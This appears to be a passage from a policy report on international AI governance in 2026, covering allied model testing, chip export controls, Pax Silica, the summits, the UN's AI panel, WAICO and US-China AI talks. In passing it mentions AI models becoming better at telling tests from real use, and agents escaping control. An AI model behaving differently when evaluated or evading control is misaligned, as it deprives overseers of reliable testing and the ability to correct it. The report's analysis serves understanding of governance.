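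American policy makes even that unlikely for now. NIST, the US standards agency, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The United States has also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations, and this could complicate any contact with CnAISDA. Other members are less constrained, and Singapore's testers have already worked with the Beijing academy on finding weaknesses in AI systems.

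### Whether voluntary work is worth much

Abiri, a law professor who teaches in China, argues that rivalry between the United States and China has reduced international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". Neither allied arrangement disproves this. The G7 code sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, and companies that follow it report on their own compliance.

Unlike the G7, the institutes never set out to bind anyone. Their network supplies a common scale for testing models, and each government decides what score a model must reach, as CSIS describes for car and aircraft safety. Common measurements would also save companies from having to prove the same thing separately in ten jurisdictions. But measurement only restrains developers if somebody with legal power uses it. The EU's AI Office could do so, because it belongs to the network and also enforces the EU's AI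 Act. The network itself has no comparable power over companies. Adan, Guest and Araujo think that developers show unreleased models to the American and British institutes largely because those governments can put pressure on them, and have advised against extending such access to all ten members.

The small membership helped with the technical work, because three teams can meet weekly and debug one another's programs, which would be unworkable with 193. It did not give every member the means to run tests, keep the United States in the third test, or secure the network's funding. Of the $11 million the United States had committed to the network, $3.8 million was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration has largely dismantled.

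So far these arrangements give outsiders little to fear, since they do not deny China chips and their methods are mostly public. RAND worries that safer and more controllable AI would encourage China to use it in its armed forces, and Chinese planners could have the same concern about American forces that benefit from allied testing. China is more likely to object on commercial grounds. If allied regulators one day require models to pass tests that grew out of the network, Chinese developers will have to meet standards that their government had no part in writing. CSIS sees this kind of influence as one of the network's benefits, because it lets the United States shape the safety practices that its own companies will have to follow.

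## Shared chips and supply chains among allies

Allies also share the physical inputs to AI (chips, chipmaking machines, minerals and energy) and try to keep China from getting the most useful ones. By December 2026, their only rules with real force were the export controls on chipmaking machines. A much larger coalition, Pax Silica, had also formed, but its members had promised one another very little.

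### Why chip controls need several countries

*Export controls* are legal limits on selling certain countries goods or technology, in this case chips and the machines that make them. The United States can do much on its own to restrict sales of finished AI chips, because American companies design most of them. The machines are harder to restrict alone, because a chip factory needs many kinds and companies in three countries make most of the important ones: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States.

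A country can withhold a machine alone if no other country makes one that does the same job. When companies in two countries make such machines, both governments must refuse a sale, or the companies in the less strict country will make it instead.

The current dispute is about immersion lithography machines, which print circuits by shining deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. ASML is by far the dominant supplier, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. American companies make none, so Washington can keep them from China only by persuading the Dutch or by threatening to cut ASML off from American technology. A Dutch ban would be less effective if Japan's Nikon could still sell its own version to China. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* puts China's domestic lithography production at roughly 1% of what the country needs, so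 its supply depends heavily on what the American, Dutch and Japanese governments decide.

Export restrictions on China could cost American and allied chip toolmakers a lot of revenue. ASML earned 27% of its 2025 revenue in China, according to CSIS. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the three American toolmakers together booked $19 billion there that year. American firms therefore have a commercial reason to want their foreign competitors under the same restrictions, apart from any worry about Chinese AI.

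### American, Dutch and Japanese rules in 2026

The American rules on chipmaking machines are tougher than the Dutch ones, but they are not very stable. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has written the chip controls as regulations, which any administration can tighten or loosen without going through Congress. The Trump administration has done some of both. It let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee, while asking partners to coordinate their own controls. In *Pax Silica*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, the technology policy analyst Pablo Chavez writes that the United States expects discipline from its partners while making exceptions for itself.

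The US administration has also extended export controls from chips to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, calls the administration's use of these controls "somewhat erratic". The administration is also assembling packages of American chips, models and other AI products to sell abroad, so it is courting Europeans as customers while they debate what would happen if it restricted their access to the best American models.

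ASML needs a Dutch licence to ship its more advanced immersion machines, but the restrictions do not cover its whole immersion range (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). Japan's position is harder to see from outside. CSIS describes "significant" and often discreet steps that the Dutch and Japanese governments have taken, partly because of American pressure, to stop toolmakers from supplying and servicing advanced Chinese factories.

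CSIS also writes that neither government can control goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international regime for products with both civilian and military uses. This seems slightly inconsistent with the steps it describes. CSIS is more convincing when it argues that a smaller regime covering all DUV machines would need slow legislative work in both countries, and that neither public is inclined to help Washington.

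In April 2026, some members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would bar exports of all immersion DUV machines to China and restrict the servicing of machines already there. Allies would have 150 days to align their rules, after which the United States could act against foreign suppliers on its own. The sponsors have since narrowed the bill, but the version Reuters saw kept the countrywide limit on immersion machines.

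The Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) said that lawmakers were trying in early December to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. By 8 December it seemed the act might be delayed until the following year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The American side is also divided. A senior European official told reporters that the White House had described the bill as Congress's own initiative.

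The Dutch government has opposed the US bill on chip exports to China for months. A minister went to Washington in June to lobby lawmakers (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). In December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended Europe's existing controls as effective, with "no leakage" (Euronews, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*, 2026).

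The Dutch government objects to the proposed controls partly because of money. JPMorgan estimates that the controls would cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10%, as 葉 notes. But the government already restricts ASML and accepts the cost. It also objects to another country's legislature making the decision, as Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing in November.

A negotiated deal would avoid that objection, but the United States now has fewer people to negotiate one. CSIS reports that the Commerce Department's export control bureau has lost many of the specialists who negotiated earlier deals and has cut back staff contact with foreign governments. The EU has no equivalent bureau, and each member state enforces its own controls, which leaves the Netherlands exposed if China retaliates against it alone.

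### The growth of Pax Silica

Pax Silica covers far more of the supply chain than the machine controls do, though it requires much less of its members. The State Department launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025. According to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*, it aims to reduce "coercive dependencies", protect the materials and capabilities that AI is built on, and let aligned nations develop and deploy AI at scale.

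Seven countries signed the founding declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined by late January (Hudson Institute, *Pax Silica*, 2026). India, the Philippines, Greece, Finland, Norway and Sweden had joined by the end of May (Howell, *Pax Silica*, 2026). Howell opposes the project and calls it a vehicle for vassalage, but Howell's list is consistent with later counts.

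Pax Silica's membership grew most with a summit in Washington in June 2026. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, lists Germany, the Netherlands, where ASML is based, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama among the new members. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) presents membership as a way to secure chip supplies and create business for European companies. French sceptics had called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Commission pointed out that the declaration is not legally binding.

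Press reports give many different sizes for the coalition, mostly because governments have signed three different texts.

| Text | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | 12 December 2025 | 7 at launch |
| Pax Silica Declaration | Late January 2026 | 9 |
| Pax Silica Declaration | June to August 2026 | 24 or 25 |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 by August |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 |

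Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, gave the figure of 24 at the time of the June summit. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from ITIF, another Washington think tank, counts 25 by August. Helberg's number was reported as a count of countries, so the EU itself may be the twenty-fifth signatory. The higher figure matches the 15 members from before the summit plus the ten new ones that the State Department named in June.

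Other discrepancies look like mistakes. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* gives eleven signatories for the December launch, and Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* includes the Netherlands in the original alliance, although the Dutch joined six months later.

The State Department has announced funding for Pax Silica. In March it said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In August it invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a system that would check cargo with cryptographic records and AI risk assessments, starting in Panama, and let qualifying shipments through faster. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing showed estimated funding of zero. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish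 from public records that any of the $250 million had been spent or that anyone had won the Panama contract.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Helberg gathered the coalition's early members in San Francisco in November for what the State Department called a Founders Retreat, and ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on the 15th. The department's statement, as reported in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), lists the seven founders (the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom) along with Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. Headlines that mention "nine countries" exclude the United States, and those that mention "eight other nations" exclude both the United States and India, so both counts agree with the official list.

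Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign later that week, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 观察者网. On 24 November a Chinese state newspaper still counted ten signatories. Ten is therefore the safest figure, which means that most of Pax Silica's members did not sign the coalition's most ambitious text when it opened for signature.

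The declaration identifies two kinds of assets for the signatories to protect. *Sensitive technologies* include goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. *Critical infrastructure* includes ports, transport and energy networks, communications and digital platforms. The signatories also agree to reduce their dependence on concentrated suppliers and to strengthen enforcement of their national protections.

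They propose five working groups to turn this into something practical:

- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI across major industries
- supply-chain cooperation, from minerals to finished systems
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI systems

The declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limits on exports to China, as 观察者网 points out. It imposes no immediate trade restrictions and does not mention China by name. The working groups may eventually agree on a control list, but the governments have not said how they will carry out their commitments or who will pay. The declaration is therefore closer in depth to the G7 code than to the Dutch licence rule, even though its subject is much more threatening to China.

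### Objections from Beijing and Europe

A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry replied the next day that AI belongs to all humanity, and that countries should not draw ideological lines in this field or form closed, exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* claimed that supply chains built without China would also raise costs, lengthen development times and deprive other countries' companies of a large market.

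The complaint about exclusion is fair, because China cannot join and the members describe themselves as "aligned partners". The complaint about ideology is weaker, given who has joined. Science and Technology Daily also contradicts itself by arguing that the pact is too feeble to change anything and that it will impose serious costs. Either claim could turn out to be right, depending on what the working groups produce.

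European governments worried about the scope of the text. Some wanted more objective tests for what counts as a sensitive technology, because a loose definition could let the United States invoke supply-chain security whenever it wanted allies to adopt a new restriction. They had some reason to worry, since in 2025 the Biden administration proposed sorting countries into groups with different access to advanced chips and placed some EU members in a restricted group. The Trump administration dropped the plan before it took effect.

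The Americans also wanted the declaration to refer to "Super Intelligence", but the Commission did not want to sign a text that seemed to regulate something other than the "artificial intelligence" covered by the EU's AI Act. The published version has a footnote, apparently written for the Europeans, explaining that for some participants the two terms mean the same thing. The Europeans missed the ceremony because member states did not authorise the Commission to negotiate until 11 November, and it did not get permission to sign in time.

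Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) describes the deeper worry as regulatory autonomy. One of the five working groups covers pro-innovation policies, and Washington has long criticised the AI Act as too strict. An EU representative had already told reporters in July that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In the same article, Omran Sharaf of the Emirati foreign ministry asked that partners help set technology controls rather than have them imposed. Abu Dhabi and Brussels rarely share a complaint about Washington, and this one closely resembles the Dutch objection to the MATCH Act.

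### Who gets in

India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates all signed in San Francisco. India is a democracy but not a Western country, and the two Gulf monarchies are neither democratic nor Western. Each country's place in the supply chain therefore explains the membership much better than shared values, which are the G7's test for entry. Chile has minerals, Panama has a canal, and the Emirates has energy, capital and the site of the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

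To join the coalition, a state seems to need both something useful to offer and a good enough relationship with Washington. CEPA argues that Washington has preferred political trust to technological weight, and notes that neither Singapore nor Israel controls a major chokepoint in AI. Real Instituto Elcano records that Taiwan, despite its chip factories, attended the launch only as a guest. China has a larger role in the mineral supply chain than any member, but it is the country the members want to depend on less. CEPA wants the coalition to define who qualifies and why.

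This makes the coalition easier to expand than a club of democracies, since members need not approve of one another's politics. But they also have less in common when a decision requires sacrifices. Qatar and Sweden, for example, can agree that ports should be secure without agreeing on much else about AI.

### Restraint and advantage

States can coordinate to restrain their own AI development, for example by capping the size of training runs or delaying the release of models that fail a safety test. They can also coordinate to gain an advantage over a rival, by pooling the inputs to AI and refusing to sell them outside the group. The two are easy to confuse because both can involve treaties, inspectors and sacrifices.

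Restraint agreements and export control agreements would need different inspections. Inspectors would visit domestic data centres to check whether a government is letting its companies build more than it promised. For export controls, they would look at ports and customs records for sales abroad that the government agreed to restrict, which is roughly what the Panama project is for.

Allies coordinate on chips and supply chains mostly to gain an advantage. The Atlantic Council describes Pax Silica as a coalition of trusted partners formed to compete with China. Some of this coordination aims to restrain AI developers less. In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This declaration appears to be the AI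 Opportunity Statement that ITIF describes.

Supporters of export controls can reply that a larger lead makes restraint easier. With a two-year lead, American developers could pause for a year, which their present lead would not allow. This is a serious argument, but it depends on those in the lead using the extra time to slow down, which the San Francisco signatories did not promise to do. Their commitment to protect technology from theft could still help with safety, since a stolen model is dangerous whoever built it.

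Controls can also slow AI by accident. China's two main memory chip makers depend on ASML's machines, and CSIS warns that cutting them off would worsen a worldwide shortage at a time when data centres are expected to take 70% of memory chips. American data centres would then cost more and perhaps open later, but developers would have no obligation to use any delay for safety work.

A single score for "cooperation" doesn't show whether an agreement slows or speeds up frontier AI development. Suppose the ten San Francisco signatories made one of two stronger agreements. The first would require each signatory to cap its largest training runs and admit inspectors from the other nine. The second would require each to give the other nine priority access to its chips and minerals, ban sales to China and open its customs records to inspection. Both agreements would be deep and have the same ten members,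 without China. The first would slow frontier development in the United States, while the second would probably speed it up.

The British government's scale for global cooperation has a mild form of this problem. Stable supply chains count towards a high score, so a successful Pax Silica could raise the score without anyone agreeing to build AI more carefully. That would be good news for a department worried about chip shortages, but one worried about unsafe models would learn almost nothing from the higher score.

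Recording the members as well would only partly help identify the purpose. A bloc without China has less reason to restrain itself, so it is more likely to be seeking advantage. But the H200 sales involve both the United States and China, and they restrain neither country's AI.

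## Global bodies that include China

China cannot join Pax Silica, but its officials have sat alongside American officials at several AI summits and at the United Nations. China has also founded its own organisation, which is open to any state, but the United States has not joined it.

### Four summits in 27 months

The AI summits have no treaty, budget or permanent secretariat. Each summit's host government picks the theme, invites the guests and drafts a closing text, so the summits have followed their hosts' interests. Britain focused on the dangers of frontier AI in 2023, France on investment and the public interest in 2025, and India on access for poorer countries in 2026.

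| Summit | Main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The split between warnings shared with China and testing among allies dates from the first AI summit, at Bletchley. There, the United States and China both acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The next day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers to test new models before release.

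The Chinese developer Zhipu AI was among 16 companies that made voluntary commitments at Seoul, although China's government signed nothing there. Each company promised to choose and state the level of risk it would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, including China and India. The American and British governments refused for different reasons. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. Redrafting the text with stronger language on security governance might have won over the British but given the Americans more to dislike.

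Both countries were among the nearly 90 countries and international organisations that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which lists voluntary initiatives on sharing AI resources, skills and uses. A senior White House official had told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The American endorsement suggests that US officials saw very little governance in the text.

The United States and China both signed at the first summit and at the most recent one, but the later text does less to address dangerous systems. The number of signatories may be part of the reason, since Bletchley had fewer than a third as many and a shorter list makes drafting easier. But the American government had also changed between the two summits, and the new one would probably have objected to the Bletchley agenda even with only 28 countries present.

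### A report that governments do not edit

The most substantial product of the summits is the *International AI Safety Report*, which diplomats did not negotiate. Governments at Bletchley asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 experts contributing. Because AI changes quickly, the team also published shorter updates between the two.

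The International AI Safety Report had an advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries, including China, but its writers made the final decisions on its contents. It makes no policy recommendations. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which gives those summaries political weight but also gives every government a chance to soften them.

The value of Bengio's arrangement became clear in 2026, when the second report was published even though the United States declined to back it. The report includes findings that governments have little reason to publicize, such as that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. A Chinese ministry and a British regulator can now start from the same account of that problem, though the report doesn't require either to act on it.

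### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN has also separated scientific evidence on AI from diplomacy. World leaders decided in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set the terms for both on 26 August 2025 in a resolution titled in Russian *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025).

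The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. Each year they must summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a way that helps policymakers without telling them what to do. Their mandate excludes military AI, which made the panel easier to agree on but leaves out the uses of AI that American and Chinese planners most fear from each other.

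The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary at the end. It does not negotiate rules. If each of the UN's 193 members spoke for five minutes, the speeches would take about 16 hours, roughly the whole meeting, and companies, researchers and campaign groups also take part. Governments can use the format to state their positions, but they have little time to persuade one another.

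The United States let the resolution pass without a vote in 2025. In February 2026, however, it voted against the General Assembly's appointment of the panel's 40 experts and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Only Paraguay also voted against, while 117 countries voted in favour. Most American allies in Europe and Asia voted with China. Despite the US opposition, the panel includes two American experts, as well as two Chinese experts.

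American diplomats took part in the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. They argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The arguments largely address different issues, regulation and access, but neither government was asking anyone to build frontier AI more slowly.

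American opposition to the UN's role is recent. In March 2024 the Biden administration led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and China co-sponsored it. That July, China led a resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, and the United States co-sponsored it. Neither resolution was binding, and each government could back the other's text while giving up almost nothing. The resolutions show that the two rivals can agree on general language at the UN when both want to, and that a future American administration could do so again.

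China has supported the UN more steadily, and it has good reason to like the venue. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, most members are developing countries, and China has spent years offering them technology. The UN also has no power to inspect a Chinese data centre.

### How China built its own organisation

China set out its general approach in October 2023 with the Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative asked states to "respect other countries' national sovereignty" when supplying AI abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). It also opposed exclusive groups and proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk.

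A more detailed Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025. Its 13 points range from data centres and open-source software to safety, and it urges governments to set up the UN's panel and dialogue. The same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Li warned the delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

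Less than a year after Li's proposal, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. Xi Jinping announced it the next day at that year's Shanghai conference. By comparison, the UN took 22 months to get from its leaders' decision to the first Dialogue.

Some of that speed came from the way China handled the drafting. In *WAICO emerges*, Hárs (2026), an international lawyer at Hungary's University of Public Service, points out that the text had circulated among the states invited to join in the first round, but nobody else could read it even two days after the signing. Hárs describes the organisation as open to any state that accepts its principles. But a state that joins later accepts a text others wrote, which is what Chinese commentators dislike about Western-led bodies.

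**The agreement.** 

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". But it is not part of the UN, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as a push to shape technology governance from outside the UN system.

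Its work is to be mostly practical. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) gives three priorities:

- building AI skills and access in developing countries, through training, joint research and technical help
- matching countries that have AI technology with countries that want it, and encouraging shared open-source projects
- supporting the UN's role and its existing goals for digital technology and development

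RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards to the plans for WAICO. Little in these plans looks like regulation, although Hárs calls WAICO the first international organization created to regulate AI. According to Xinhua, Chinese officials have promised that joining will place no "unnecessary" constraints on a member's AI development, and presumably each member will judge which constraints are necessary.

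### Votes, money and members

According to Xinhua's summary, the agreement covers decision procedures and membership, and members are to act on the principles of sovereign equality and consultation. The summary does not specify whether a majority can outvote a minority. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* finds that unanimity makes states more willing to join, because others cannot easily exploit them, but slows decisions. Majority voting is quicker, but it would make WAICO much less attractive to the United States, which would have one vote among dozens in a body that China had assembled.

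Hárs could find no public budget either. Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, but this is China's promise, not WAICO's budget. It comes to 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of the 130 or so developing countries in the UN's Group of 77. That would help a small ministry with no AI specialists but do little to narrow the gap in compute.

The 29 original signatories were Russia, Belarus and Serbia in Europe, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela and Nicaragua in Latin America, 12 countries in Asia and ten in Africa. Eight more countries (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Viet Nam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total was 38 by mid-August. A foreign ministry spokesperson gave the same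 figure on 9 November in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), so the early growth seems to have stopped.

The United States did not join, nor did any EU member, Japan, South Korea, Australia or New Zealand. Several countries that China might have hoped to win over, including India, Thailand and Singapore, also stayed out. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the July conference. Many governments therefore attended without signing.

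Hárs attributes India's absence partly to Pakistan's membership. Other reasons must also have mattered, because India already sits with both Pakistan and China in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body. India had also joined Pax Silica by the end of May, and may not have wanted to annoy Washington so soon afterwards. Hárs is more persuasive on Europe, where governments have built their AI rules around human rights, a subject missing from almost everything officials said about WAICO at its launch.

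Signing did not make WAICO operational. China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Russia's government accepted it that month, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026). Chinese officials were still talking in November about getting the organisation running. By then it had members and a headquarters but no programmes, though it is too early to fault it for that.

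### Open to all, or the core of a second bloc

Without the United States, WAICO is not universal in the sense used here. Although its membership is open, it could still be a bloc, depending on what its members do together and whether that requires them to keep others out.

The membership list gives some support to the idea of a bloc. It includes Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela, which have all been targets of American sanctions, and none of the rich democracies. If members adopt common technical standards based on Chinese products, they may later find it expensive to buy from anyone else, which could create a bloc even without rules against outsiders.

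Several WAICO members also belong to allied groups. Kazakhstan is in both WAICO and Pax Silica. Viet Nam signed the WAICO agreement after joining the G7's Friends Group, and Kenya, which Hárs counts among the WAICO founders, is a member of the allied network for testing models. Xinhua says that joining WAICO does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties, and members have so far acted as if this is true.

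The United States has been less comfortable with overlap. By August, officials in Washington had drafted a letter warning the governments that signed the AI Opportunity Statement against "duplicative initiatives" and adding that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Stanciuc notes that the draft named neither China nor WAICO and had not been sent. If Washington did make countries choose, some of those that belong to both groups would leave WAICO, and those that stayed would have fewer ties to the United States. The letter could therefore help create the closed Chinese bloc it is meant to prevent.

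For now, WAICO is best described as a China-led organisation with open membership and few obligations. It looks more like a development agency than an alliance. Without the United States, even a strict WAICO rule on frontier AI would not cover most frontier developers.

### Do risks that cross borders need universal rules?

Supporters of universal bodies point out that AI's dangers cross borders. A hacker can download an open-weight model released in Hangzhou and use it against a hospital in Manchester, so a safety rule that covers only China or only Britain leaves a gap. Supporters also argue that states are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made this case at the Shanghai conference, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

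The record only partly supports the argument about consent. Governments left out of a group tend to object to it, as China has with Pax Silica. But including a government doesn't guarantee its agreement. The United States had a seat at the UN and a say in the terms of the scientific panel, and it still voted against appointing the panel's members.

The argument about borders is sound, but it supports including particular countries more than including many. A cyberattack can come from anywhere, so wide membership helps trace attackers and warn victims. But limiting the models that make the worst attacks possible depends mostly on the two leading powers.

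Critics reply that consensus weakens texts because every added government can remove sentences it dislikes. The New Delhi Declaration fits this description well. The Paris statement is harder for critics to explain, since it was also voluntary and vague but still lacked two of the most important signatures. Weakening a text does not reliably secure agreement when governments disagree about its purpose.

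The critics also complain, correctly, that none of these bodies can verify anything. The summits, the UN panel and WAICO have no inspectors, and China's emphasis on sovereignty makes inspection harder to ask for. In a paper it took to the UN in July 2026, China wrote that all countries have the right to choose their own path of technological development. A verified cap on training runs would limit that right for every country, including China.

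Small membership has not produced verification either, as the G7's unchecked company reports show. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took more than a decade to negotiate, has 193 members, including the United States and China, and its inspectors visit chemical plants in both countries. Wide membership and inspections can therefore go together, at least when the leading powers have decided to eliminate a weapon, but the United States and China have made no such decision about frontier AI.

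Broad bodies have done best at establishing shared evidence, which requires neither inspectors nor unanimous approval. Bengio's report continued after losing American support, and the UN panel can keep working despite an American vote against it. However, the United States and China set up a direct channel to tell each other about serious AI incidents rather than using the UN or a summit.

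## Agreements between the United States and China

Coordination between the United States and China brings together rivals that allied groups keep apart, but it leaves out nearly every other state. The two countries together hold about 82% of the world's AI compute, and they can negotiate without having to satisfy anyone else. However, either government can end the dialogue by withdrawing.

### From Geneva to Washington

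American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and security officials led both teams. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Joe Biden left office.

When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already said so in 2022, but this was new for China. The statement required little of either side, and neither can verify whether the other's launch systems use AI. But it showed that the two governments could agree on a narrow question about AI while still disagreeing about chips.

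CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* describes only light discussion of AI when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Neither government mentioned AI in its public account of the meeting.

On September 24, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their "first" AI dialogue during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first within the trade talks, but the two countries had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, wanted an emergency hotline and a common understanding of the main dangers, such as AI agents that escape control.

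The trade talks give the United States and China a regular time to discuss AI. They also make it easy for either government to suspend the AI dialogue over a tariff, or to ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety.

The agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthrough, though the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told reporters the working-level contacts looked like an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

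### Two versions of the September agreement

The United States and China each published their own account of what they had agreed, and the accounts differ slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
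| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so both texts probably mean the same thing. Berkowitz reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese version doesn't contain it. The difference could matter later because researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. An official who wanted to keep quiet about an accident with a less capable model could argue that no "SI incident" had occurred.

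At a press briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested that China had given in to the American approach. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the reporter said that China had always wanted broad international cooperation, including ethical rules, while the United States wanted something limited to safety and warnings between particular parties. The reporter asked whether China was changing its position and whether a two-country mechanism was enough to govern AI worldwide. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

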